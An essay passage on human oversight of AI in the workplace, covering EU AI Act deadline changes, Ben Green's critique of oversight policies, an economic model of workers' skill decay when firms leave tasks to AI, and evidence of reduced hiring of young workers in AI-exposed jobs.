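| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements for some products if the safety laws covering those products protect people equally well.

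The Omnibus softened another duty that covers almost all AI at work, including coding agents. Article 4 used to require organisations to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the law requires no specific level. The EU's reason was that the stricter duty was a burden, especially on smaller firms. But a programmer who understands language models very well may still miss a billing error, because knowing how AI works is different from knowing how to do the job.

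### Can a rule make people good at oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and argued that most people can't provide the oversight they require. People follow bad advice, overrule good advice and struggle to tell them apart. He also thought that the policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who checks its output, and then blame that official when the system goes wrong.

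Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm was suitable for the decision and give evidence that people could oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review and reject the plan.

One reply is that some people do oversee AI well, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often did when their tool's scores were too low. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can be effective if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight never works, but it leaves much of Green's argument intact, because somebody still has to check that these conditions hold. Article 26 covers power and training better than it covers independent information.

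Another reply is that the evidence of failure is weaker than it looks. Sánchez concludes that the medical evidence comes from single studies or ones with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. But this uncertainty doesn't justify basing a law on the assumption that overseers will succeed, so Green's demand for evidence still stands.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in 2023 that people who oversee AI do more than catch errors. An official can explain a decision to the person it affects, take responsibility for it, or slow down a process that is moving too fast. An overseer who catches few errors may still be worth having for these reasons, but the law shouldn't then count her as protection against the AI's mistakes.

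Green's objection seems strongest against the requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically did worse when the advice contained errors. Requiring deployers to plant errors and report what share their overseers catch would provide much better evidence than a training certificate.

### The trade-off between output now and skill later

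Laws matter more if firms wouldn't otherwise keep their overseers competent. A firm has some incentive to, since it needs someone to take over when its AI fails. A June 2026 model by Singh and colleagues helps explain why this incentive may not be enough. The model has two periods, and the firm decides how much work to route through a worker who is less accurate than the AI.

| Symbol | Meaning |
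|---|---|
| s | Share of tasks the worker gets right alone |
| α | Share the AI gets right when it works |
| π | Chance that the AI fails and the worker has to do the task |
| h | The worker's engagement, from 0 (left to the AI) to 1 (fully involved) |
| δ | How much her involvement affects the result when the AI works |
| φ and γ | How fast she learns, and how fast she loses skill |

When the AI works, the share of tasks done correctly is α + δh(s − α). Because s is lower than α, involving the worker lowers output. When the AI fails, the share is just s, so the firm depends entirely on her skill. By the next period, her skill has become

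s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s).

The worker gains skill if the part in square brackets is positive and loses it if it is negative. Her skill stays constant when h equals γ/(φπ + γ). If φ is 1 and γ is 0.2, she needs an engagement level of 0.5 to keep her skill when the AI fails 20% of the time, 0.8 when it fails 5% of the time, and 0.95 when it fails 1% of the time. The formula expresses Bainbridge's irony, because a more reliable AI gives her fewer chances to practise alone and so requires her to be more involved the rest of the time.

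In a worked example with those same values, the AI gets 90% of tasks right when it works and fails 20% of the time. The worker gets 60% right alone, and δ is 0.05. The firm has 1,000 tasks a year. In the second year it leaves everything it can to the AI, because the model has no later year to prepare for.

| Invented example | Correct in year 1 | Worker's skill in year 2 | Correct in year 2 | Total |
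|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker left out in year 1 | 840 | 55.2% | 830.4 | 1,670.4 |
| Worker fully engaged in year 1 | 828 | 64.8% | 849.6 | 1,677.6 |

If the firm engages her, it gets 12 fewer tasks right in the first year and 19.2 more in the second, so engaging her is worthwhile. If it expects the AI to fail only 10% of the time in the second year, the gain halves to 9.6 and the firm will leave her out. That may be reasonable, since she will have less to do. The example ignores wages, but in the model the firm has to pay a more skilled worker more, which makes it less willing to train her.

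### When the worker can leave

The problem gets worse when workers can take their skill to another employer. Suppose two identical firms face the choice above, and half of each firm's workers swap places after the first year. A firm that engages its workers bears the full loss of 12 tasks but gets only half the benefit. Its rival gets the other half without sharing the loss.

| The firm's gain in correct tasks | Rival engages its workers | Rival doesn't |
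|---|---|---|
| Firm engages its workers | +7.2 | −2.4 |
| Firm doesn't | +9.6 | 0 |

Each firm does better by not engaging its workers, whatever its rival does. If neither engages them, both gain nothing, although each could have gained 7.2 if both had. The economist Gary Becker explained in 1962 why firms won't pay for training that is equally useful at other firms, and thought workers would pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned. That is harder if pay follows fixed bands, as Singh and colleagues assume it does.

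In the example, workers move at random, but real workers may prefer a job that teaches them something. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second motive for firms to engage workers, since firms that can't compete on pay can compete on how much skill their jobs build. When workers care little about building skill, firms engage them less than a single firm with no rivals would, as in the table. When workers care a lot, a firm may keep them engaged even in the last period, when it has no future failures to prepare for.

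A firm that only wants a fallback involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and their wages are lowest. But a firm competing for staff may prefer workers who are nearly as good as the AI, since involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their market wage the most. Competition for staff may therefore help skilled workers stay skilled but do less for beginners.

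In the model, two kinds of progress in AI also have different effects. If workers can change employers, firms engage them more when the AI does better work while functioning, because there is more to learn from it. Making the AI fail less often can raise or lower engagement. In one of the paper's examples, one of two identical firms trains its workers and the other hires them afterwards. The firm that doesn't train earns about 4% more per worker. But the AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, far more often than anything a firm would normally rely on.

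The model's numbers are assumptions not drawn from data, so it can show why a firm might underinvest but not how many do. It also assumes that everybody knows when the AI has failed. A radiologist or a code reviewer has to notice the failure, which is the hardest part of oversight. The equation for output also doesn't account for the fact that a worker who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results if she catches the right errors. If it did, firms would have more reason to keep her involved.

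The firm in the model, however, bears all the losses from its failures. When a hospital misses a tumour or a bank wrongly refuses a loan, much of the harm falls on others, so the hospital or bank has less reason to pay for a good checker. Fines and liability can restore some of that incentive if someone can trace the harm to the checker's lack of skill.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

A firm makes a similar choice when it decides whether to hire a beginner for the kind of job in which future overseers learn their trade. If an AI can already do most of what she would do in her first two years, the firm is mainly paying for the skilled worker she might become, and she may leave before then.

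The best-known evidence on young workers in jobs exposed to AI comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use American payroll records. Their *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) reported a 13% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. In their August 2026 update, employment in this group was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

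The gap compares these young people's employment with that of others, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. It can grow just because firms hire fewer beginners while employment elsewhere rises. It also doesn't show that firms are underinvesting in skill, because a firm that correctly judged it would need fewer programmers in future would cut its junior hiring too.

AI may not be the cause, either. Many of the jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home. Beginners learn partly from having experienced people nearby, so remote work could have made them slower to train and less attractive to hire. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American firm and found that, before the pandemic, those who sat near all their teammates got about a fifth more feedback on their code. The advantage largely disappeared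 when the offices closed. Sitting together also lowered senior engineers' output, so firms may have welcomed the change to remote work.

The timing counts somewhat against this explanation, because remote work took off in 2020 and the gap opened after late 2022. But heavy hiring in 2021 could have hidden the effect for a while. The Stanford economists also reported in 2025 that the decline extended to jobs that people can't do remotely, which suggests that remote work isn't the whole story, though it could still explain part of the gap. The two causes could reinforce each other if a beginner at home asks a chatbot the questions she would once have asked a colleague.

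It matters which explanation is right, because bringing people back to the office won't help much if AI has taken the work they used to learn from. Either way, a profession that hires fewer beginners will have fewer experienced people later. If one in three junior programmers becomes a senior reviewer, 300 hires produce 100 reviewers, and cutting hiring by 19%, to 243, reduces that to 81. Firms could make up the difference by promoting a larger share of their juniors, but only if those juniors have learned enough to do the job.
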